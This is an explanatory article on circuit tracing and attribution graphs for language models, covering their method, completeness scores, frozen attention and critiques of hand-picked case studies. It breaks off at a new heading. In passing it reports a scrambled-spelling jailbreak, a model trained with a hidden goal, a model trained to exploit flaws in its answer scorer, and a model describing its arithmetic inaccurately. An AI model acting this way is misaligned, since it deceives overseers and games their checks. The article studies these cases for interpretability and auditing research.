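# Circuit tracing and its critics: how far attribution graphs explain language models

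## How circuit tracing works and what it was said to show

Circuit tracing is a method for describing the steps a language model takes from a piece of text to the next word it produces. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal parts of the model influenced which others in producing a particular output. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the method on 27 March 2025 in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and tries it mainly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

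The running example is a prompt from the second paper, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Both would produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal computation.

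### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer of the model adds something to it. Attention layers move information between positions, for instance from "Dallas" to the final "is". MLP layers (short for "multi-layer perceptron") process the information at a single position, using large collections of simple units known as neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

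$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Since every component only adds to the stream, its final state is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can ask how much each one mattered.

Attention has two parts. One sets the attention pattern, which is how much each position draws on each earlier position. The other determines what information travels along that pattern.

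Most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. This makes it harder to trace the model's computation neuron by neuron. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. It is still unclear how serious an obstacle polysemanticity is. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies with plain neurons and gets analogous results, but notes that neurons tend to be harder to interpret than learned features.

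### Building a substitute

Anthropic's way round the problem is to train a second network whose units are easier to read. This network is a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Its units are called features, and each is active on few inputs and often seems to stand for one concept, such as Texas. At every layer the CLT takes in the residual stream $x^\ell$ and computes feature activations

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell)$$

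where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. From the features of that layer and all earlier layers, the CLT then tries to reproduce the output $y^\ell$ of the original MLP:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the squared gap between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and $y^\ell$ plus a penalty on feature activity, which keeps most features inactive most of the time. Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Nothing in the training objective requires features to correspond to concepts, so it is an empirical and somewhat surprising finding that people can make sense of many of them.

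In a simpler design, the per-layer transcoder (PLT), features reproduce only the MLP output of their own layer. CLTs give graphs with shorter paths. On one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path from input to output of 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. But CLTs take a lot of compute to train. They estimate in the same paper that training one for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

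Once a CLT is trained, researchers can replace every MLP layer with its reconstruction from features. The resulting replacement model is a rough copy of the original because small errors compound from layer to layer. The best version for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

For each prompt, researchers build and trace a local replacement model, which corrects the replacement model in two ways using the original model's run on that prompt. They copy the original's attention patterns and some scaling factors, and hold them fixed. They also add back the difference between the original MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction at every layer and position. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes.

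The local replacement model now matches the original model's output exactly because it is built to, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

### From the Dallas prompt to a graph

Fixing the attention patterns has a large mathematical payoff: the input to each feature becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The graph has four kinds of node, namely the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

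$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target, summed over every path through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. With invented numbers, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 5 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a strength of 0.4, the edge has a value of 2. The edges into the "Texas" feature sum to its total input before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing backward stops at them.

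Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, and the next step, pruning, removes most of them. The software rescales the edges (ignoring their signs) so that those entering each node sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the software keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. Ameisen and colleagues describe these thresholds as arbitrary, set by hand as a compromise between keeping the important paths and producing a readable graph.

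A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes, and researchers do most of the remaining work by hand. To label a feature, a researcher reads the snippets of text on which it is most active and checks which output tokens it makes more or less likely. Features in early layers are usually easy to label because many respond to one particular word. Late-layer features that push the model towards a particular token are also usually easy, and get labels such as "say Austin", but features in the middle layers take more judgement.

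The researcher then merges features that play similar roles into a supernode. The "Texas" supernode in the Dallas graph includes a feature that is active on text about law and government in Texas. The researcher ignores the feature's connection to law because it has no obvious bearing on the question. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering algorithms for this step but found none that could produce all the groupings they needed.

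After these steps, the Dallas graph has only a handful of boxes. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin" features. The researchers use these boxes to write the narrative, a plain-language account of the mechanism in which the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

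The graph also contains positive connections running straight from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, without going through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues write that two-step reasoning exists alongside "shortcut" reasoning, and they mention the direct connections again in a later list of common patterns. They emphasize the two-step path, though, and a short retelling can easily leave out the direct one. The opening question was whether the model works through Texas or relies on a direct association, and it seems to do both. The two-step account alone doesn't show how much each path contributes.

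The last step, intervention, is the only one that tests the graph against the original model's behaviour, so it is important evidence for whether the graph is accurate. Researchers change the activations of chosen features inside the original model and check whether other features and the output shift as the graph predicts. In the Dallas case, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for the method, to build a Dallas graph for the small open model Gemma-2 2B. They found "Texas" features there too, and the same kind of swap gave the same result.

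### The published stories

Besides the Dallas example of two-step recall, five of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies matter most here:

- When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun.
- For 36 + 59, one route through the model arrived at a sum of roughly 92 while a parallel route worked out that the last digit was 5, and the two combined to give 95. (Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one.)
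- Prompts for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese ran through many of the same features in the middle of the model, with language-specific features supplying the right word at the end.
- Faced with a cosine it could not compute and a user's suggested final answer, the model wrote out an intermediate result that the graph traced back to the suggestion.
- Features that lead the model to say it can't answer appeared to be active by default, and features for a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppressed them.

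The paper also covers medical diagnosis, refusals, a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training) and a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal.

Lindsey and colleagues call the graphs hypotheses about the original model. They describe their case studies as "existence proofs", meaning concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in a certain context, and call the cases a biased sample. They say they gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

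An existence proof needs only one case, but in that case the mechanism must be present in the original model, not only in the substitute model. A graph can't establish that by itself, so the papers pair their graphs with interventions.

The method has since spread beyond Anthropic. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues replicated and extended the work jointly with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

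### Where the objections arise

Critics raise four main objections, each concerning a specific step in the procedure. The two Anthropic papers themselves describe most of the underlying weaknesses in some detail, so the disagreement is largely about how much those weaknesses matter.

Researchers choose which prompts to study before any computation, and later choose which graphs to publish. Barez and colleagues complain that work across the field often reports carefully selected examples and may leave out failures and coverage statistics. Lindsey and colleagues do report a success rate, but it depends on their own judgment of what counts as satisfying. A hand-picked prompt can support a claim that a mechanism exists in at least one case, but not a general claim about how Claude writes poetry or recalls facts.

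Attribution graphs leave out some of the model's computation because of the local replacement model and pruning. Whatever the CLT fails to reproduce ends up in error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Because attention patterns are held fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, when asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but did not show how the model had singled out 1945. Newer tools address part of this problem. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability software, now offers one from the OpenMOSS group that also traces attention.

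The complaint that the graph describes a substitute stems from the CLT's training, which rewards matching the outputs of the MLP layers regardless of the steps that produced them. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a PLT graph shows a seven-step path made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features, along with "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforce each other. The CLT graph collapses this path into features at the first layer and doesn't show the mutual reinforcement. This makes it much easier to read, but also wrong if the original model really does contain that reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for the degree to which the substitute computes by the same steps as the original. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* broadly supported CLTs as a way of discovering structure, but found hints that they may break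 a computation into different parts than the model does.

Finally, researchers label features, group them and tell a story about them, and the clear diagram that results may make readers feel they understand more than they do. Addition allows a rare check on the labels, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature is active. When Ameisen and colleagues did so, they found they had mislabelled several features. One that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 had looked, from text examples alone, like a feature for sums ending in 5. Most features can't be checked this way, and a box marked "Texas" or "unknown name" looks just as authoritative when the label is wrong. Barez and colleagues warn that current practice in the field rewards explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful. Lindsey and colleagues settled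 their labels and groupings before measuring the results of their interventions. This prevents a team from adjusting the labels and groupings to fit the results, though the team can still choose ones that fit a story it already expected to find.

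## How much of the computation the graphs capture

The objection about missing computation is the easiest of the four to quantify, because every path traced backward from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error node. The share of influence that starts in error nodes roughly measures how much of a prediction the graph leaves unexplained.

### Two scores and a worked example

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that starts at the prompt and passes through features, rather than starting at an error node. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average fraction of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

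The exact formulas appear in a November paper from ByteDance on training CLTs, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*. Let $N$ be the matrix of rescaled edge weights used for pruning and $B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots$, so that $B_{t,v}$ is the influence of node $v$ on the output $t$ over all paths. With $E$ for the prompt tokens and $F$ for the active features,

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}$$

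$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}, \qquad f_v = \sum_{u \in E \cup F} N_{v,u}$$

In the second formula $v$ runs over the features and the output itself, which counts with a weight of 1.

Take a tiny graph in which the output draws 0.6 of its input from a single feature and 0.4 from an error node. The feature draws half of its own input from the prompt and half from another error node. Only one route leads from the prompt to the output, and it carries 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the influence, which is the replacement score. The remaining 0.70 starts in error nodes, 0.40 of it directly and 0.30 by way of the feature. For completeness, the output has a fraction of 0.6 and a weight of 1, and the feature has a fraction of 0.5 and a weight of 0.6:

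$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.6} = \frac{0.9}{1.6} \approx 0.56$$

The replacement and completeness scores differ because replacement multiplies along a path while completeness averages over nodes. If every node in a graph drew 90% of its input from features and prompt tokens, completeness would be 0.90 at any depth, but replacement would be 0.81 for paths of two steps and 0.59 for paths of five. Replacement is therefore the relevant score for an explanation that runs from prompt to answer, while completeness is more relevant to a claim about a single step.

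Both scores ignore the signs of the edges, and both describe the local replacement model, not the original.

### The measured gaps

The 2025 figures come from two models. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest CLT had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, with 235 active features per token. For the 18-layer research model, the error was 11.5%, with 88 active features per token. The error percentages measure the mismatch in MLP outputs, so they don't directly give shares of influence on the answer.

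The example scores come from the 18-layer model. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. The PLT graph had scores of 0.37 and 0.78, so about 63% of the influence in that graph started at error nodes, compared with about 39% in the CLT graph. Haiku's CLT reconstructs its model less accurately, so there is no reason to assume its graphs score as well.

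The CLT and the PLTs have nearly equal completeness scores, and the CLT's higher replacement score seems to come mostly from its shorter paths. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length on the capital-cities prompt gives 0.60 for the CLT (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 for the PLTs (0.78^3.7), both close to the measured replacement scores. This is a rough estimate that mixes two prompts. But part of a high replacement score could come from collapsing steps, as the CLT did on the Copenhagen prompt, without the graph covering more of the original computation.

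All of these scores are for unpruned graphs. Pruning lowers them, because removed nodes count as errors. On a prompt about the acronym of a fictional "International Advanced Security Group", Ameisen and colleagues' default setting kept 55 nodes, with a completeness of 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes gave 0.87, and keeping 27 gave 0.58. The diagrams that most readers see are even smaller. The team deliberately did not score these, because they leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that mark a prompt as a maths problem. Such diagrams can be scored, however. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia calculates both scores for hand-grouped graphs and credits only the features that a user has grouped.

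A harsher test is to run the replacement model without error nodes to correct it. Under this test, the best CLT for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only about 50% of the time. The prompts were harder than average because the researchers kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure probably understates agreement on everyday text. It still shows how much the local version depends on its corrections.

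Graphs built with newer transcoders still miss part of the computation. Zhuo and colleagues trained four kinds of CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, and scored them on the same 100 prompts. Replacement scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness scores from 0.889 to 0.902. In *CLT-Forge*, which presents an open-source library for training CLTs, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report higher scores on two smaller models.

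| Model | Transcoder | Reconstruction error | Active features per token | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | CLT, 30 million features | 21.7% | 235 | – | – |
| 18-layer research model (2025) | CLT, 10 million features | 11.5% | 88 | 0.61 (one prompt) | 0.80 (one prompt) |
| 18-layer research model (2025) | PLTs, 10 million features | – | – | 0.37 (one prompt) | 0.78 (one prompt) |
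| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B (2026) | CLTs | 20–30% | – | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (November 2026) | four kinds of CLT | 27–32% | 289–452 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.89–0.90 |

The rows don't form a trend, because the models, prompts and numbers of active features all differ. A score can also rise without anyone understanding more. Among Zhuo and colleagues' four CLTs, the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-highest replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths through the graph but also give a reader more nodes to interpret. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which builds graphs over whole conversations, reports that both scores rose as conversations went from two turns to six, for reasons that remain unclear.

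Averages also hide differences between layers. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of the Qwen model the same number of active features, the unexplained variance was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36, and under 4% in the last. An intermediate step like "Texas" would most naturally occur in the middle layers, between processing the prompt and producing the answer. If Haiku's errors are distributed similarly, its graphs are least complete around the steps that make the narratives interesting.

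Some of what a transcoder fails to reproduce may not matter. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built replacement models from the most active plain neurons plus a small trained correction. These had much higher reconstruction error than per-layer transcoders, yet their predictions were closer to the original model's. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture does not affect behaviour. The comparison slightly favours neurons, because the correction was trained partly to match the original's predictions, while transcoders are usually trained on reconstruction alone. The result is still a good reason not to assume that an error of 21.7% means a fifth of the model's reasoning is missing. The neuron graphs also had lower replacement scores than graphs from one widely used family of transcoders, so the replacement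 score is a poor guide to how well a replacement model works on its own.

In the worst cases there is almost nothing to trace. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals to get round safety training. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had activated the refusal features. They note that such text is unlike the CLT's training data. Scores measured on ordinary text are therefore weak evidence about odd or adversarial inputs, which are often the ones a safety researcher wants to explain. Unsatisfying graphs are common in any case, since Lindsey and colleagues were satisfied with the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

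### What frozen attention hides

Neither score measures how much the graphs miss by not explaining how attention patterns form. The graphs treat these patterns as fixed, so influence that travels along them counts as fully explained as long as it starts in a feature or a prompt token. A graph could therefore score close to 1 even if it leaves out the most important part of the computation.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the first "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model produced "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. It doesn't explain the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word rather than to "visiting" or "sad". Earlier research had already answered this for very small models, in which some attention heads (the units that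 make up an attention layer, each with its own attention pattern) attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might count as a step backward on this example. They found many prompts on which frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap. How strongly a head at one position attends to another depends on a score that multiplies the residual streams at the two positions. If each residual stream is approximately a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

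$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (u_i^\top W u_j) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at the attending and attended positions, $u_i$ and $u_j$ are their directions, and $W$ is a matrix of the head's weights. Researchers can then list the feature pairs that contributed most.

For "Aunt Sally", the important heads combined a general tendency to attend to names with a more specific tendency to attend to the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features only in their effect on where a selected 3–10% of heads attended. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

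The multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War gave a more mixed result. The new analysis found heads that attend to "correct answer" features, more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. Suppressing those features on 1945 and adding them to a wrong option changed the model's answer. The researchers then tried to trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Features for 1945 and for the end of the war contributed, but error nodes hid the inputs from other words. The reconstruction gap therefore still prevented a full explanation, even with the attention gap partly filled.

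In another case, Haiku had to say in one prompt whether a banana is yellow and in another whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model worked out the colour of a banana and compared it with the one stated, as they had expected. The features on "banana" that fed into the answer didn't clearly differ between the two prompts, but the heads that carried their influence did. One group of heads attended when the colour fitted and another when it didn't, and adjusting the colour features that these heads responded to could change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The comparison took place in the attention pattern, so a graph that takes the pattern as given can't show it.

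Tracing attention this way has drawbacks. The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the team had to place features at every layer to keep each route one head long. Two ways of doing this produced graphs dominated by error nodes, so the team settled on sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express the residual stream as features. This kept errors down, but effects through MLP layers no longer add up in a simple way, so the edges may hold only for very similar inputs. And although positions compete for attention, the method doesn't automatically reveal why a head ignored the other positions.

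Another approach, described in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), is to give GPT-2 extra training to make its attention patterns sparse. Accounting for 90% of the attention effect behind an edge then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. The resulting graphs are much simpler, but they describe a modified model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* leaves the model unchanged and splits the space in which a head compares two positions into a few readable components. None of this is standard yet. Draye and colleagues still freeze attention in the graphs from their 2026 library, and they list fixing that as future work.

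### Features that are switched off

Attribution graphs show only active features, which keeps them small, but sometimes a feature matters because it stayed off. On the Michael Jordan prompt, for instance, the suppressed "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph omits them by default. The researchers found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", where they were active. This works when someone already suspects what to compare. With tens of millions of inactive features, there is no general way to find the few that would have mattered.

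The same restriction affects predictions about interventions. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) used small open models (Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M) and autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active at each position. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. A standard graph assumes the active set stays the same, so it misses any feature that becomes active. On one pair of layers, the graph's typical error in predicting the change in feature activations was 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Recomputing the active set reduced this error to 0.121.

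This result is less damaging for standard graphs than it sounds, because the corrected predictions were less accurate about how the model's output would change on a grammar task. In an autoencoder without a fixed quota, the features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change in activations, so some of the effect comes from the quota. Li also did not test CLTs of Anthropic's design.

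### What the gaps do to a claim

A large error share matters least for the claim that a path exists. If a graph contains a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", influence through error nodes elsewhere doesn't remove it. The path may still be an artefact of the substitute model, but that is a separate problem, which a higher replacement score wouldn't rule out. The error share does limit how much the path explains. Edges can be negative, so unseen influence might push against "Austin", or it might push towards it by another route. The existence of the path therefore doesn't show that it decided the answer.

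Claims about the main path are harder to support. In the tiny graph, the feature supplies 0.6 of the output's input and the error node 0.4, so the feature is safely the largest direct influence. But the route from the prompt through the feature carries only 0.30 of the influence, and the other 0.70 has no known origin, so that route may not be the main one. For a more realistic case, suppose a graph with the 0.61 replacement score from the telephone prompt contained just two routes from the prompt. If all the unexplained influence belonged to the weaker route, the stronger one would need more than 0.50 of the total to stay ahead, or about 82% of the explained influence.

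That is the worst case, and if the missing influence is divided up much like the visible influence, the ranking holds even when the graph captures far less. But the heavy errors in the Qwen model's middle layers and on the scrambled request suggest that the missing influence is not a random sample. The graph for the Dallas prompt contains both a direct route and one through Texas. We can't tell from the scores alone which matters more, and interventions are better suited to that question.

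Attribution graphs give the weakest support to claims that something is absent from the computation. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the first graph contained no sign of what had directed attention to the name, but later experiments found features that did. Anyone who had taken the graph as a full account would have wrongly concluded that those features played no part. Similarly, in the cosine example, a path from the user's suggested answer to the model's intermediate result is evidence that the model used the suggestion. But a researcher would have to rule out a calculation in the error nodes, the attention patterns and the features omitted from the graph before concluding that the model attempted none of its own. An auditor trying to show that a model has no hidden goal faces the same problem, with less idea of what to look for.

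## Case studies: choosing the prompts and building the story

Each published attribution graph covers a single prompt that researchers chose, and its story depends on further choices they made. The graphs are best read like medical case reports, which describe one patient in detail and can establish that a drug is able to cause a reaction, but not how often it does.

### Which prompts became case studies

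Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they selected their cases and report a success rate of roughly a quarter. In the rhyming case, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the model may not always plan, or that the CLT may lack features for some of the planned words. Haiku could therefore be planning anywhere from about half to nearly all of its rhymes, depending on how many of these features the CLT is missing.

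"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The paper doesn't list the prompts that failed or explain how the researchers chose the candidates, so it is hard to estimate from this figure how often the method would work on other prompts. A team that tries short factual questions will probably do better than one that tries random web text.

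Ameisen and colleagues publish some failures, such as the "Aunt Sally" prompt. They also say their case studies concentrate on behaviour where the interesting part is not how attention patterns form. The showcase prompts therefore over-represent computations that the method can describe.

Choosing the neatest graphs can also raise the share of misleading ones. Suppose a team traces 100 prompts and gets 25 satisfying graphs, but 5 of those are neat by accident and describe something the model doesn't do. Those 5 are 5% of the graphs traced but 20% of the graphs the team might publish. Interventions should catch some of these errors. Lindsey and colleagues say they tried to run validation experiments only after judging a case interesting. If they kept to this, they at least didn't choose cases because they had passed validation.

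### Casper's objection and the reply to it

In 2023, two years before the Anthropic papers, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that hand-picked examples harm research as well as mislead readers. If researchers judge methods by their most attractive results, they will end up improving best-case performance, while safety depends on the average or worst case.

Much of Casper's criticism concerned earlier studies of image models by Chris Olah and his collaborators. Olah is also an author of both Anthropic papers. Casper compared the striking pictures at the top of one of these studies with typical output from the same kind of technique, which was much harder to describe. He also pointed out that a large network contains a huge number of possible subnetworks. Anyone who searches through them and presents the most coherent ones, without correcting for the size of the search, may be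 presenting coincidences. He complained that papers on small, simple tasks didn't explain the choice of tasks, so readers couldn't rule out that the researchers had kept only the ones that worked.

His remedy was benchmarks in which someone else sets the problem. For one of them, he and his co-authors planted 12 hidden triggers in an image classifier and tested whether nine interpretability methods helped people identify them. Even the better methods succeeded less than half the time on average, which a selection of good examples would not have shown.

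The usual reply is that the published cases are meant as existence proofs. One solid example is enough to show that a language model can represent a rhyme word before it starts the line, even if tracing many other poems revealed nothing. Lindsey and colleagues go further and say that qualitative investigations are the best way to judge a method's value, just as a microscope is judged by the discoveries made with it. Casper also thought exploratory work was worth doing, but he objected to it taking up most of the field's effort and wanted researchers to be clear about how far it was from practical use.

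Both sides are right about different uses of the method. A scientist can study whichever prompt gives a clear view, but a safety auditor has to explain the behaviour that people are worried about, and the prompts that produce it may well be among the three-quarters that gave no satisfying graph. Lindsey and colleagues accept this, writing that finding no problem in a model with their present methods would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

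### Claims that need a denominator

One well-tested case can refute a universal claim, such as "language models never look ahead". But it can't show that models do something usually, rarely or more often than something else, because those claims depend on how many cases out of a total show the behavior.

Lindsey and colleagues mostly respect this distinction, but they write in their introduction that Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally, and they later call parallel mechanisms the norm. Both claims are about frequency, yet they rest largely on what they call a biased sample. Parallel mechanisms may well be common, but graphs from prompts that suited the method can't show that they are common on other prompts.

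Some of their results do include totals. In one case study, they examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. They found a feature for those flaws and tested it on 100 short chat exchanges. It was active in all 100, but in only 1 of 100 when the same text appeared without the chat format. If the exchanges were a random sample, these counts justify a stronger claim than any single graph could, that the feature is very likely active in at least 97% of short chats of that kind. If the true rate were 97%, the chance of 100 hits in a row would be only 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

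Other totals are harder to interpret. In a random sample of 25 poems, the team injected features for "rabbit" and "green" at the point where planning seemed to happen, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. (Since 70% of 25 is not a whole number, this presumably means 35 of 50 injections.) This measures how often researchers can steer a rhyme, not how often the model plans one unaided. It is also unclear what counted as a success, since one of the lines displayed as a successful "rabbit" injection ends with "timid hare".

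In the multilingual case, the team grouped 27 features as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts (English, French and Chinese), but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The overlap in activity supports the idea that the model represents the concepts in a shared form, but the smaller overlap in the graphs suggests that the features that mattered most to the answer varied more between languages than the simple diagram implies.

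Even a good tally of results across prompts may cover only one model, and a claim about "language models" would need a sample of models too. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how mechanisms develop during training, notes that most circuit analysis looks at a single model, often at a single checkpoint (one saved stage of its training).

### Graphs for prompts that nobody picked

Ameisen and colleagues built graphs for prompts they hadn't chosen by hand. They drew 260 snippets from a public text collection and used them to calculate average scores. They also link to a few of these graphs, sampled at random.

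The curated prompts include "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", while the sampled ones include a piece of a patent ("the optical fiber 104 is optically", followed by "coupled") and what looks like film dialogue ("Goodbye." "Good", followed by "luck"). The team did not write and test a story for each of the sampled graphs, so the sample shows how much of the computation the graphs cover on fairly ordinary text, but not how often a researcher could turn one into a correct story.

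Labour is part of the reason. Anthropic said in its public announcement that even short prompts take a few hours of effort. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained reader can usually get the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting validation. At two hours each, 260 graphs would take one person about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks. A random subset of 50 would take two and a half weeks. Testing the stories would add to this, but a well-funded lab could staff it, so labour doesn't fully explain why the 2025 papers include no such study.

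Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, come closer to reporting the missing total of cases tried. They group features by fixed rules instead of by hand, and try every swap within four families of prompts on Gemma-2 2B. For state capitals, they take the prompt for each of the 50 states and try to change the model's answer to the capital of each of the other 49.

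| Prompt family | Swaps tried | Answer redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a given city | 2,450 | 72.8% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% |
| Founder of the company that makes a given product | 132 | 41.7% |
| First name of the painter of a given painting | 90 | 18.9% |

These success rates are best-case, because Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as a success if any attempt worked. For each swap, they tried seven combinations of feature groups and, when the default strength failed, searched for a better one. Random groups of features rarely worked even with the same search, so the successes don't come merely from disturbing the model.

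They had developed their rules on state capitals, and they tried the other families partly because they feared the rules wouldn't work for anything else. The result for books suggests this wasn't the main problem. Still, the Dallas example alone would have been a poor guide to the result for paintings. Even among the capitals, a few states, including Nevada and Vermont, hardly ever worked as the target.

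The history of the Dallas prompt also gives some support to Casper's worry. Hanna and colleagues used it to demonstrate their software library. Birardi and Paulo also started from it, and it was the only one of their 50 state prompts for which they had a human-labelled graph for comparison. Tools developed on one famous prompt may work better on that prompt than on others. But Ameisen and colleagues used their scores on random text to guide improvements to the transcoders, so the showcase prompts were not the only influence on the method.

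Hand-picked cases are still common in newer work. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended circuit tracing to a model that takes images as well as text. Much of their evidence consists of case studies, including one on an association between Mars and the space shuttle. Human experts drew the circuits, and the team judged intervention results by inspection. The team ran its experiments on the replacement model, so a successful intervention is weak evidence about the original model.

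### From the prompt to the story

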